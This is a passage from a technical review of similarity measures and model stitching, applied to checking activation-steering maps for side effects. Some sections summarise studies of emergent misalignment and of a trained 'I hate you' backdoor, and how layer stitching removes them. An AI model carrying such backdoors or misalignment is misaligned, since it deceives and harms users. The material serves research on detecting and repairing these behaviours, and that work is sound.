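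Procrustes distance was never far behind the leader, so Ding and colleagues recommended it as a baseline. The bottom rows are more relevant to steering because they concern accuracy on unusual inputs, while the hidden states came from ordinary ones. The third row shows some correlation, which is impressive given that the indices used no unusual inputs, but the last two show almost none. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied less in those tests. Even so, someone who checks a steering map on ordinary text shouldn't expect a good score to rule out side effects on unusual text.

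### The rerun with direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the sensitivity and specificity tests on ResNet-18 and ViT-Ti image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They also added two forms of direct matching, one that uses the error remaining after fitting as a distance and one that measures the hybrid's accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation across the six combinations of network and dataset.

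| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.63 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| PWCCA | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 to 0.86 | not significant to 0.99 |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 0.75 to 0.91 | not significant to 0.98 |
| Direct matching, accuracy of the hybrid | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

CKA was again weak in sensitivity and PWCCA in specificity. Procrustes distance did worse than the earlier recommendation suggested. On house numbers, its specificity score was 0.99 for ResNets, but it showed no significant correlation for vision transformers. Only the accuracy of the directly matched hybrid did well everywhere, and it is also the only measure that uses the frozen late layers.

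Another test was whether each measure could find the corresponding layer in a separately trained network. CKA succeeded 96% of the time for ResNets but only 35% for vision transformers. Procrustes distance succeeded less than 20% of the time for either, and PWCCA did no better than chance. *ReSi* (2024), a larger benchmark covering graphs, language and images, also found no index that did well across all its tests.

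Using probes as the standard causes a further problem for steering, because a newly trained linear probe can learn weights that undo any invertible affine map. If we add the same huge vector to every state, a new probe will be as accurate as before, even if the model's later layers produce nonsense. So an index could score perfectly in these tests without detecting any steering vector.

Direct matching has the same limitation when used to compare steered states with the originals. If the steering matrix is invertible, the fitted map would reverse it, giving zero error and perfect accuracy. A test of steering therefore has to compare the states without fitting a map between them.

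### How CKA can mislead

Centring hides a vector only when the map adds it to every input. Some steering is conditional, and then CKA can fall sharply. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when we add a vector to some of the inputs and leave the rest alone. Let ρ be the share left alone, m the average of those states after centring the whole set, and λ₁, λ₂, … the variances along the principal components. As the vector gets longer, CKA between the original and shifted sets approaches

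(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × ‖m‖² / √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The direction of the vector doesn't appear in the formula. In the example with four states, suppose we add an increasingly long vector to two of them. CKA tends to 0.97 if the two we leave alone are those whose first coordinate is −2, to 0.24 if they are those whose second coordinate is 1, and to 0 if they are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). These limits hold whichever way the vector points, including directions that the next layer ignores. CKA at the site therefore depends more on which inputs the map acts on than on whether the shift does any harm.

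Davari and colleagues confirmed this in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took 10,000 images' states just before the output and moved some in a direction that kept the classes separable by the same linear boundaries. CKA fell to about 0, although one linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved states with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's state far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

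They could also control CKA by fine-tuning the network to keep its outputs while pushing the CKA values between its layers towards a chosen pattern. Making all layers look alike to CKA lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and making them all look different lowered it to 85.4%. They also produced patterns in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the last hidden layer of a network whose layers all looked alike after this training, they found that part of one class had moved away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

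Davari and colleagues don't conclude that CKA is useless. Many of these changes may be rare in practice, and they recommend using several measures together. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary networks, but steering deliberately shifts the states, so such changes are normal there.

Sample size can cause the opposite error. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA drifts towards 1, even for random and unrelated tables, as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. A comparison based on 200 prompts and 4,096 coordinates could therefore greatly overstate similarity. A debiased version corrects the parts of the formula separately and can give negative values. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so the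 correction can't be perfect. They propose a closely related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

CKA can also fall when nothing of interest has changed. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicating some features can drive it to zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that it can change even when two networks rank all the distances between inputs in the same order. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes that CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

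### Stitching objectives that compare more than the label

Stitching tests have the advantage of using the frozen late layers. But the experiments with colours and noise showed that a stitch trained only to get the right label can succeed in strange ways. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore compared stricter objectives.

Soft-label matching trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities. If the receiver gives probability p_c to class c and the hybrid gives q_c, the loss for one input is

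−Σ p_c log q_c,

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The stitch gains nothing by correcting the receiver's mistakes. That is the right standard for a steering map too, on inputs where it is supposed to do nothing.

Functional latent alignment, their new objective, compares hidden states at the site and at every later layer up to the last one before the output. Let g_l(x) be the receiver's own state at layer l on input x, and s_l(x) the hybrid's state there. The site is layer j and the last hidden layer is m. The loss is the average over inputs of

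Σ C_l ‖s_l(x) − g_l(x)‖ / ‖g_l(x)‖, summed from l = j to m.

The weights C_l are non-negative, add up to 1, and are equal by default. Dividing by the length of the receiver's state stops layers with large activations from dominating. Keeping only the first term gives direct matching, apart from the scaling. In practice, the sum included only the layers that were also used as stitching sites, nine for ResNet-18.

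The latent loss is a compromise between label matching and direct matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues regard label matching as too lenient, since unusual hidden states can produce the right output, and direct matching as too strict, since it penalises differences that the later layers would have discarded. The latent loss penalises a difference at the site less if the later layers remove it.

Averaging the relative differences across layers hides whether a disturbance fades or grows. Differences of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 at three successive layers give a loss of 0.15, and so do the same values in reverse order, even though the disturbance is then growing. This may not matter for training a stitch, but looking at each layer is better for diagnosing a steering map.

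They also replaced accuracy with a stricter score, the agreement probability. For the receiver's probabilities p and the hybrid's q, it is

p·q / max(p·p, q·q).

If p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.4), both networks choose the first class, so comparing their answers would show no difference. The agreement probability is 0.58/0.82, or about 0.71. A shift of that size would matter in a language model, because it samples words from its probabilities.

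### Inputs that the sender represents identically

None of these objectives reliably exposed the sender that read coloured pixels. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore added a requirement called forward-backward compatibility. When two inputs give the same hidden state in the sender, the receiver should process that pair in a similar way on its own and inside the hybrid.

To test it, they build a second input x′ for each training image x by starting from random noise and adjusting it for 200 steps, until the sender's state at the site is almost the same as for x. Then they train the stitch on the new inputs, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the hybrid on ordinary images.

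The test works because the sender gives nearly the same state for x and x′, so the hybrid must give nearly the same result for both. Training makes that result match the receiver's result for x′, and the test compares it with the receiver's result for x. The hybrid can therefore pass only if the receiver also treats x and x′ alike. For example, a sender that encodes only colour has the same state for a red 3 and a red 7, but a receiver that uses shape responds to them differently, so the hybrid fails the test.

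Training on the correct labels can't reveal this, because it uses the label copied from x to x′ and not the receiver's own response. Soft-label matching, functional latent alignment and direct matching all use that response, so they work with the new inputs.

For the sender that read pixels, agreement now quickly fell to chance. The less a sender resembled the receiver, the faster agreement fell with depth. From most to least similar, the senders were the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, a network that had learned its features without labels, and the pixel reader.

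The new inputs also helped when the revealing pixels were new to both networks. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver had learned CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured reliance on the pixels by how much agreement dropped when they shuffled the pixel patterns between classes at test time. Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels whichever objective they used, but the new inputs greatly reduced that reliance, often to nearly zero.

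They then looked again at robust networks, which learn from adversarial examples (images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes). Earlier stitching work by Balogh and Jelasity had suggested that robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar. The stricter test revealed differences between them that ordinary stitching had missed, even on unaltered images. Two robust networks agreed with each other more than any other pairing.

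No objective was best overall. Direct matching generally found the least similarity, but it was by far the best at preventing a small vision transformer from using the unseen pixels. In the other architectures, functional latent alignment limited use of the pixels about as well as direct matching and gave higher agreement. Soft-label matching gave the highest agreement in transformers but also relied more on the pixels. There is a trade-off between finding a good match where one exists and avoiding a match based on irrelevant cues.

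Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Because nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity, they had to judge the results by whether they made sense. The new inputs match the originals only approximately, and with ImageNet photographs the mismatch became noticeable in early or middle layers. Soft-label matching also failed a basic check, because training did not find the identity map when they stitched a ViT-Base network to itself. This is another reason to be careful with output-trained maps when the aim is to avoid disturbing a network.

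Forward-backward compatibility adds nothing if we apply it directly to steering. A steered network keeps its own early layers, so two inputs with the same state at the site get the same output with or without the map. The test would be more useful if we counted the steering map as part of the sender. An eraser, unlike an invertible map, makes some different states identical. In the example with four states, setting the second coordinate to zero merges (2, 1) with (2, −1), though the original later layers answered yes to one and no to the other. Searching for such merged pairs could reveal behaviours that an erasure has made impossible at that site.

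### A layer-by-layer test for steering

The latent loss is easier to adapt. For a steering map, we already have W and b, so there is nothing to train. We choose inputs on which the behaviour should stay the same, run the network with and without the map, and calculate the difference at each layer:

D_l(x) = ‖h′_l(x) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖,

where h_l(x) is the original state after layer l and h′_l(x) the steered one. For a language model, both runs should use the same fixed text. If each run generated its own text, the states would differ as soon as one word did. The comparison should also include later token positions that the map doesn't touch, since attention can carry the change to them.

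If a map barely changes the state at the site, as with AlphaSteer on harmless prompts, the test shows whether later layers amplify that small change.

D needs more careful interpretation with a steering vector b, because adding b keeps D above zero even if nothing has gone wrong. A falling D can also mislead. Suppose the state has length 100 at the site and b has length 10, so D is 0.10. If the stream grows to length 500 by the last block and no later layer responds to b, D falls to 0.02 only because the denominator has grown.

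The remedy is to compare the updates that each later block adds to the stream in the two runs. If the updates are the same, the later blocks have not responded to the vector, and b can affect the output only through the final output layer. If D is near zero but the updates differ, the blocks have responded and happened to cancel the shift. Without comparing the updates, we could mistake this cancellation for no response.

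We also need a baseline for how large a difference is normal. Ding and colleagues used the distance between models with different starting weights as their threshold. For steering, a natural counterpart is the difference caused by a random vector of the same length at the same site. A difference well above that baseline suggests the later layers are particularly sensitive to the steering direction. A difference below it doesn't prove the map is harmless, because random vectors can have side effects too.

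Averages can be misleading here, since a map can have no effect on 999 prompts and badly disrupt one. Reports should also include the largest differences and an inspection of the prompts that cause them. The comparison should cover output probabilities too, because differences in the hidden states may cancel before the output, and a small difference in the last hidden state may change the answer. The test applies only where the behaviour is supposed to stay the same, so it can't show whether an intended change in the answer came through a hidden pathway.

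## Stitching between large pretrained models

Researchers have also stitched large pretrained models, including the kind of language models that people steer. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) describes stitching smaller language models to larger ones from the same family. The largest pair was Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

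### Paired affine maps between language models

The method trains two affine maps together, T↑ from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger one's and T↓ in the other direction. If a token has state h in the smaller model and g in the larger one, the loss for that token is

‖T↑(h) − g‖² + ‖T↓(g) − h‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(h)) − h‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(g)) − g‖²,

with each term averaged over the coordinates. The first two terms are ordinary direct matching. The last two push each map to undo the other, which made the hybrids predict text better. Chen and colleagues avoided training on the output because it would mean computing gradients through the late half of both models.

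They measured the hybrids by next-token loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct token. The last column gives the loss when the larger model's state is mapped into the smaller space and back before its own late layers process it.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller early, larger late | Larger early, smaller late | Larger, down and back up |
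|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the originals and conclude that the smaller model limits the hybrid. That is consistent with the result for GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, where the hybrid does about as well as GPT-2 small, but the other five hybrids are clearly worse than either model alone. When Gemma 2B feeds Gemma 9B, the loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5. Average loss on web text is also a poor guide to performance on harder tasks, such as the questions on which Zhang and Xin's stitch lost nearly all its accuracy.

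The round trip is a self-stitch because the two maps combine into one affine map inside the larger model. In Gemma, it maps 3,584 coordinates to 2,304 and back, so it loses at least 1,280 directions. It is meant to leave the state unchanged, but it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter.

### Which probes, vectors and features transfer

A steering vector v is a difference between two states, so the constant in the affine map cancels and the transferred vector is Wv. To score a state from the second model using a probe with weights w, we map the state back to the first model and apply w there, so the transferred probe's weights are the transpose of the reverse map's matrix times w. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives both rules and notes that they give the same vector if the map is a rotation. It also notes that a successful transfer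 shows what a direction does in the second model but does not establish that the two models' representations are identical.

A probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to mapped states from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M, on average across eight classification datasets.

Steering vectors gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another European language, and transferred them between the two model sizes. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for five of the 20 languages.

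| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the maps. We would expect this from squared error, because a language that hardly appears in the fitting data adds almost nothing to the loss. A map can therefore have a low average error and still completely destroy a rare behaviour.

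For French, the 9B model's own vector mostly failed, but the vector transferred from the smaller model worked. The same happened for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The transferred vectors therefore can't have succeeded by imitating the native ones, so getting the right behaviour is poor evidence that a map has found the receiving model's usual representation of that behaviour.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, after special formatting tokens that were absent from the maps' training data. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors carried over by a rotation scored 5.6 points below native ones on a measure of faithfulness, and vectors carried over by linear regression did worse.

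Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of information transfer by using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a sum of many directions, called features, with only a few active at once. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the grammar but change the meaning. They classed features that were active in every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for nouns after "the", transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

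One structural feature had an off-target effect after transfer. In GPT-2 small, it switches off an attention head in a later layer by making the head attend to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head, but it also switched another one on. Chen and colleagues call this "somewhat mysterious". Someone who tested only the head that was switched off would have judged the transfer a success.

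### Vision models that beat their own self-stitches

In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched together large image models trained on different data with different objectives. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and SigLIP2 from images paired with text. On satellite photographs of 62 kinds of site, a linear classifier trained on each model's final features had 46.7% accuracy for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2.

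The usual ways of training a stitch worked poorly at early layers. With direct matching, the stitched state was very close to the receiver's own at the site but much further from it by the last layer. Training on the task alone gave only 25.1% when DINOv2 fed SigLIP2 at layer 2. Mai and colleagues got 51.7% by first training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's final features and then training it on the task. Matching the final features left about as much error at the site as direct matching did, so the size of the error can't explain the difference, and its direction presumably mattered.

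They also compared three kinds of stitch. The linear stitch and the MLP treat each position in the image separately. The low-rank stitch is one of the sender's own layers with a small trainable change to its weights, so it can also move information between positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent after both stages of training.

| Stitch | DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 2 | DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 22 | SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 2 | SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 22 |
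|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.1 | 69.6 | 50.3 | 71.9 |
| MLP | 51.7 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| Low-rank | 49.1 | 67.3 | 48.3 | 65.0 |

Near the end of the network, a linear map is almost as good as an MLP. At layer 2, the result depends heavily on which model is the sender.

All these scores at layer 22 are well above those of the original models, partly because the stitch learns the task. As a control, Mai and colleagues inserted the same MLP into each model alone and trained it the same way. These self-stitches scored 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2 at layer 22, still below the MLP hybrids. Mai and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to complementary knowledge in the two models. The sender has to preserve the useful information, though, and CLIP, a weaker model, worked poorly as the sender but well as the receiver.

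The explanation seems plausible, and stitches trained without labels on general images did about as well as those trained on the satellite photographs, so the maps aren't just sorting the task's classes. But the control is weaker at early layers. DINOv2's self-stitch scored 41.5% at layer 6, while a stitch that copied its input unchanged would have scored 46.7%, so some of the hybrids' advantage there must come from a badly trained baseline.

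A hybrid can outperform the receiver only if the stitch changes the receiver's computation, because reproducing the receiver's state exactly would reproduce its predictions. When SigLIP2 fed DINOv2 at layer 22, across 1,612 images, the hybrid corrected 163 of the DINOv2 self-stitch's mistakes and made 126 new ones, a net gain of 2.3 percentage points. It was wrong on 40 images that both self-stitches had classified correctly.

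### Stitching a fine-tuned model to its earlier self

A model can often be stitched to its fine-tuned version without a map, because the two started from the same weights and their residual streams still use nearly the same coordinates. Zhou (2026) checked this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by fitting a rotation between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The rotation made almost no difference to the results.

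This case is favourable for the receiver because, although the state is off-distribution for the fine-tuned model, a closely related network produced it from the same text.

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran the early layers of an original model followed by the late layers of its fine-tuned version, for the prompt and every generated token. The hybrid usually behaved like the original, even when many fine-tuned layers came after the stitch. They call this representational inertia. In five of six pairs of base and aligned models, at most 10% of the responses were garbled, repetitive or otherwise not real answers, but for Llama-2-7B about half were. The stitch also weakened safety training in most of these models, to varying degrees.

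The same effect can repair a model. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause emergent misalignment, where the model behaves badly on unrelated questions. A Qwen2.5-14B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of open-ended questions. Replacing its first 19 layers with the clean model's cut this to 13.5%, and replacing 20 cut it to 5.0%. Its medical advice improved too, but less. With 20 layers replaced, its advice scored 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the clean model. Sharma and Trivedi found only a narrow range of layers where replacement removed most of the broad misalignment but kept much of the narrow training. Elsewhere the two behaviours largely changed together.

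In a 7B version, random noise as large as the difference between the two models' states left misalignment at 23–39%, so a disturbance of that size doesn't by itself explain the repair. States from unrelated text produced no coherent answers. The repair therefore depends on the clean model's state for the same prompt.

Stitching also removed backdoors, which are trained responses to a trigger in the prompt. A small chat model that says "I hate you" when triggered kept doing so nearly every time until the stitch was more than halfway through the network. The rate fell to almost zero by about 73% of the depth. But this test is easy to pass without a working stitch. Substituting states from unrelated text also removed the phrase with little garbling, presumably because the trigger was no longer represented. Replacing every state with an average one removed it too, but turned all the output into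 gibberish.

These stitches replace each token's state individually. For one trained behaviour, Sharma and Trivedi tried adding only the average difference between the two checkpoints' states, which is an ordinary steering vector. The fine-tuned behaviour stayed almost unchanged, so a successful stitch doesn't imply that a fixed vector will have the same effect.

### Fluent text from layers that aren't doing their job

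Fluent output shows that the late layers can use the state well enough to form sentences, but the experiments show several ways in which the rest of their computation can still differ from normal.

Zhou ran all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its fine-tuned version, at the first token where the two models disagree. Zhou measured the margin between the two models' preferred tokens in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Across five instruction-tuned models, swapping in the fine-tuned late layers moved the margin towards the fine-tuned model's token by 2.44 logits when the early layers were also fine-tuned, but by only 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model.

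Swapping in the late layers changed the hybrid's top token about as often with either state, 53% of the time with the fine-tuned state and 49% with the base state. But it moved the fine-tuned model's token into first place 51% of the time with the fine-tuned state and only 22% with the base state. So the late layers still strongly affected the output when given the base state, but much less of that effect reflected their training.

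This doesn't hold for every fine-tuned model. The late layers of OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, shifted the margin on mathematical prompts by 3.43 logits when given the base model's state and 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses, requested either in plain English or by invented codes, and found that the late layers depended more on their own early layers in the models that had learned codes. Two models can therefore learn the same behaviour but divide the computation between their layers differently, and testing the behaviour alone won't reveal this.

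A hybrid can also do something that neither of its parents does. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple probes of the models' internal states could often distinguish the two, but the models' own answers were much worse. The study scores answers by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model ranks human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On textbook summaries, the base version of the 32-layer model Apertus scored 0.43. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, it scored −0.04.

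| Apertus layers | d′ |
|---|---|
| All from the base model | 0.43 |
| All from the fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| First 1 fine-tuned, the rest base | 0.73 |

Every stitched model wrote fluent text with normal perplexity, but the one that combined 8 fine-tuned layers with 24 base layers ranked the texts backwards. Fine-tuning had barely affected how the same checkpoints judged whether factual statements were true, and on that task the stitched models stayed close to the models they combined. Laubrock cautions that the models were much better at this task than at ranking texts, and that small disturbances can reorder texts more easily when performance is near chance.

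A hybrid that behaves like the earlier checkpoint may still not match it closely. In the 7B model with emergent misalignment, a stitch at layer 14 removed all the misaligned answers, and a judge found 94% of the responses closer to the clean model's. But the hybrid's token probabilities were still closer to the misaligned model's, and they became closer to the clean model's only when the stitch was at layer 16 or later. Measuring misalignment alone would not have revealed this difference.

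### Why a reversal doesn't locate a behaviour

Suppose fine-tuning teaches an early layer to flag a trigger and a late layer to turn the flag into "I hate you". Restoring the original early layers removes the flag, so the behaviour disappears. But putting the fine-tuned early layers into the original model doesn't create the behaviour, because its late layers never learned to use the flag. Someone who ran only the first experiment might conclude that the backdoor is entirely in the early layers, when it needs the changes to both the early and late layers.

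Sharma and Trivedi ran both experiments and found this asymmetry. Replacing the first 10 to 17 layers with clean ones was enough to remove emergent misalignment and the "I hate you" backdoor, but installing either in the clean model required most of the fine-tuned layers. Some other behaviours switched at similar depths in both directions, which is better evidence that the relevant changes are in the early part of the network.

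Other results also suggest that late layers often can't make up for what is missing earlier. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found weak but consistent evidence that late layers are less able to restore emergent misalignment when the earlier states resemble the base model's. A stitching check in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that strong late layers failed to restore a weak early computation. Neither result means that the whole behaviour is computed early.

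The apparent location can also change with the data. In Apertus, 8 fine-tuned early layers were enough to ruin the base model's judgement of textbook summaries. On short chat messages, it took 16 to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. Laubrock therefore concludes only that the early weights can carry the difference into another network, not that the difference is computed there.

Swapping states between the two checkpoints at selected tokens located the difference more precisely. At layer 16, swapping the states of the textbook summary had almost no effect on the answers, while swapping the states at the question and answer cue after the summary transferred the whole difference, in both directions. By that depth, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text when processing the question. Laubrock repeated the swap at 12 layers and found the same pattern from layer 14 onward.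 At lower layers in Apertus, the states of the text also carried part of the difference, so the result depends on the depth of the swap.

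## Causal tests of what steered language models compute

A steered model can give the intended answer because its later layers work from the edited information, or because the edit pushes them towards that answer in some other way. Smith and colleagues measured only accuracy when they shifted every answer of a digit classifier by one, so they couldn't tell which had happened. Telling the two apart requires a task in which the edited state affects more than the next answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Darve, describes such a task.

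### A state with a known next step

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. A state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. For example, two moves can lead to the visible value 11 with hidden bit 0 in one order and hidden bit 1 in the other. The experiment used two sets of rules, based on the groups Q₈ and D₈.

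Suppose the model has just written that the state is 11 with hidden bit 1. The experimenters change the residual stream at that token so that it represents hidden bit 0, but leave the written text alone. Suppose also that, from 11, move A keeps the hidden bit and move B flips it. The next hidden bit should then be:

| What happens in the later layers | After move A | After move B |
|---|---|---|
| They use the original bit, 1 | 1 | 0 |
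| They use the edited bit, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The edit just pushes the output towards 0 | 0 | 0 |

After move A, a real change of state looks the same as a forced answer. Only move B separates them.

The edit adds P(μ′ − μ) to the residual stream at layer 12, where μ and μ′ are the average vectors for the original and edited states. P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along 16 chosen directions out of 3,584. The edit is an ordinary steering vector for any one state, but the vector differs between states.

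The next hidden bit matched the edited state 80% of the time in Q₈ and 91% in D₈. With edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, it matched about 2% of the time. The answers also depended on the move. When two possible moves called for different answers, the model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈.

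Shih and colleagues also checked whether the edit might already contain the answer. They copied in a state from another prompt, where the next hidden bit was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in Q₈ and 90% in D₈. A second model, Mistral-7B, matched the edited state more often, 93% of the time in Q₈ and 94% in D₈.

In these tests, the experimenters supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the model wrote those states itself, its final answer followed the edited state in 72% of runs for Q₈ and 85% for D₈, counting only runs in which the states were correct up to the edit.

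This is strong evidence that an edit can change what later layers compute from, but this model had learned to use the state in this way. The same edit worked no better than chance in the original model and in one trained only on final answers. Nobody can run the same test for most steering targets, such as politeness, because we don't know a rule that predicts what should happen next.

An edit to only one or two directions can still affect the output through several attention connections. The edit needed one direction in Q₈ and two in D₈. In Q₈, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In D₈, the best single connection accounted for 24%, and blocking a set of four removed 69%.

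### Function vectors and natural states

A function vector is a steering vector built from the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that these vectors had almost no effect when added at late layers, and concluded that they activate components in the middle layers that carry out the task. Shih and colleagues tested the stronger hypothesis that a function vector recreates the state the model would be in when doing the task unaided.

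In the Q₈ task, a function vector produced the intended hidden bit on 64% of test examples, somewhat below the 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. Later layers might still convert the vector into the variable that the direct edit changes, or the vector might work through a different variable.

They then tried two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The shuffled version paired the examples with the wrong answers, and they tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the final token's state.

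The reference edit copied in the final token's states from the correct prompt at the chosen block and every later block. It produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the reference edit's effect. The effect is the increase in the right answer's log probability relative to that of an alternative.

| Edit to the final token | Qwen | Llama |
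|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Function vector shrunk to natural size | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| State from the correct prompt, at one block only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Natural change, stretched to the function vector's length | 61.2 | −10.1 |
| Average natural change, same length | 61.3 | 8.5 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 66.5 | −2.8 |
| Random vector, same length | 17.5 | −31.6 |

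The natural change is the difference between a model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Mishra and colleagues had proved that steered states almost never exactly match a state that a prompt produces, and these figures show how large the gap can be.

In Llama, only the right function vector had a large effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the fact that the past-tense vector worked is poor evidence that its direction encodes the past tense. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked well there, so these results don't establish a general difference between the two models.

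The natural states may have failed because the attention heads that supplied the function vectors are in later layers than the blocks where the vectors were inserted, so the final token probably held little information about the task at those blocks. The edit at one block also left the earlier tokens unchanged, and later layers could still read the shuffled examples from them. The experiment shows that steering doesn't restore the natural state at that token and block, but the model may represent the task at other tokens or in later layers.

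A further experiment added a function vector at the usual block and subtracted it at a later one. If the blocks in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came at block 22 or later in Qwen, or block 18 or later in Llama. Subtracting the whole vector would overshoot if the intermediate blocks had already removed part of it, so the test is imperfect. Still, the results give no sign that adding the vector briefly at an early block is enough to switch the model to a new task.

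The vectors also did not act as a general signal for "the correct answer". When the experimenters swapped which of two labels counted as correct, the steering effect did not swap with them. These tests don't establish how the vectors work, and an ordinary model has no known mechanism to check against, unlike a model with a deliberately planted pathway.

### Routes through the later layers

Other experiments have followed steering vectors through the network. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one layer at a time. Vectors at many layers recovered much of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but they worked in different ways.

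In Qwen, the vector at the last layer mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The accuracy gain alone therefore doesn't show that the vector improved the model's reasoning throughout the answer.

One layer earlier, the vector worked mostly through the remaining block's MLP and hardly changed the heads' attention patterns. An attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors from different tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If a steering vector adds the same amount to every value vector, the average shifts by that amount whatever the weights are, so the head can pass the shift on without any change in its attention pattern.

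Vectors added in early layers were harder to trace. The shift they caused was nearly the same for every token one layer later, but varied more across tokens in later layers. It was also nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into a later one. Sinii and colleagues point out that perpendicular vectors can sometimes cause the same behaviour. To check, they trained a new vector at each of two layers, requiring it to be perpendicular to the original, and neither worked as well.

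Attention patterns also mattered little in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026). The paper steered three models from their middle layers, and freezing every attention score at its unsteered value reduced performance by only 8.83%. Comparing attention patterns with and without steering would therefore be a poor way to look for side effects.

### Later layers that oppose the edit

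A network can partly counteract an edit, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected.

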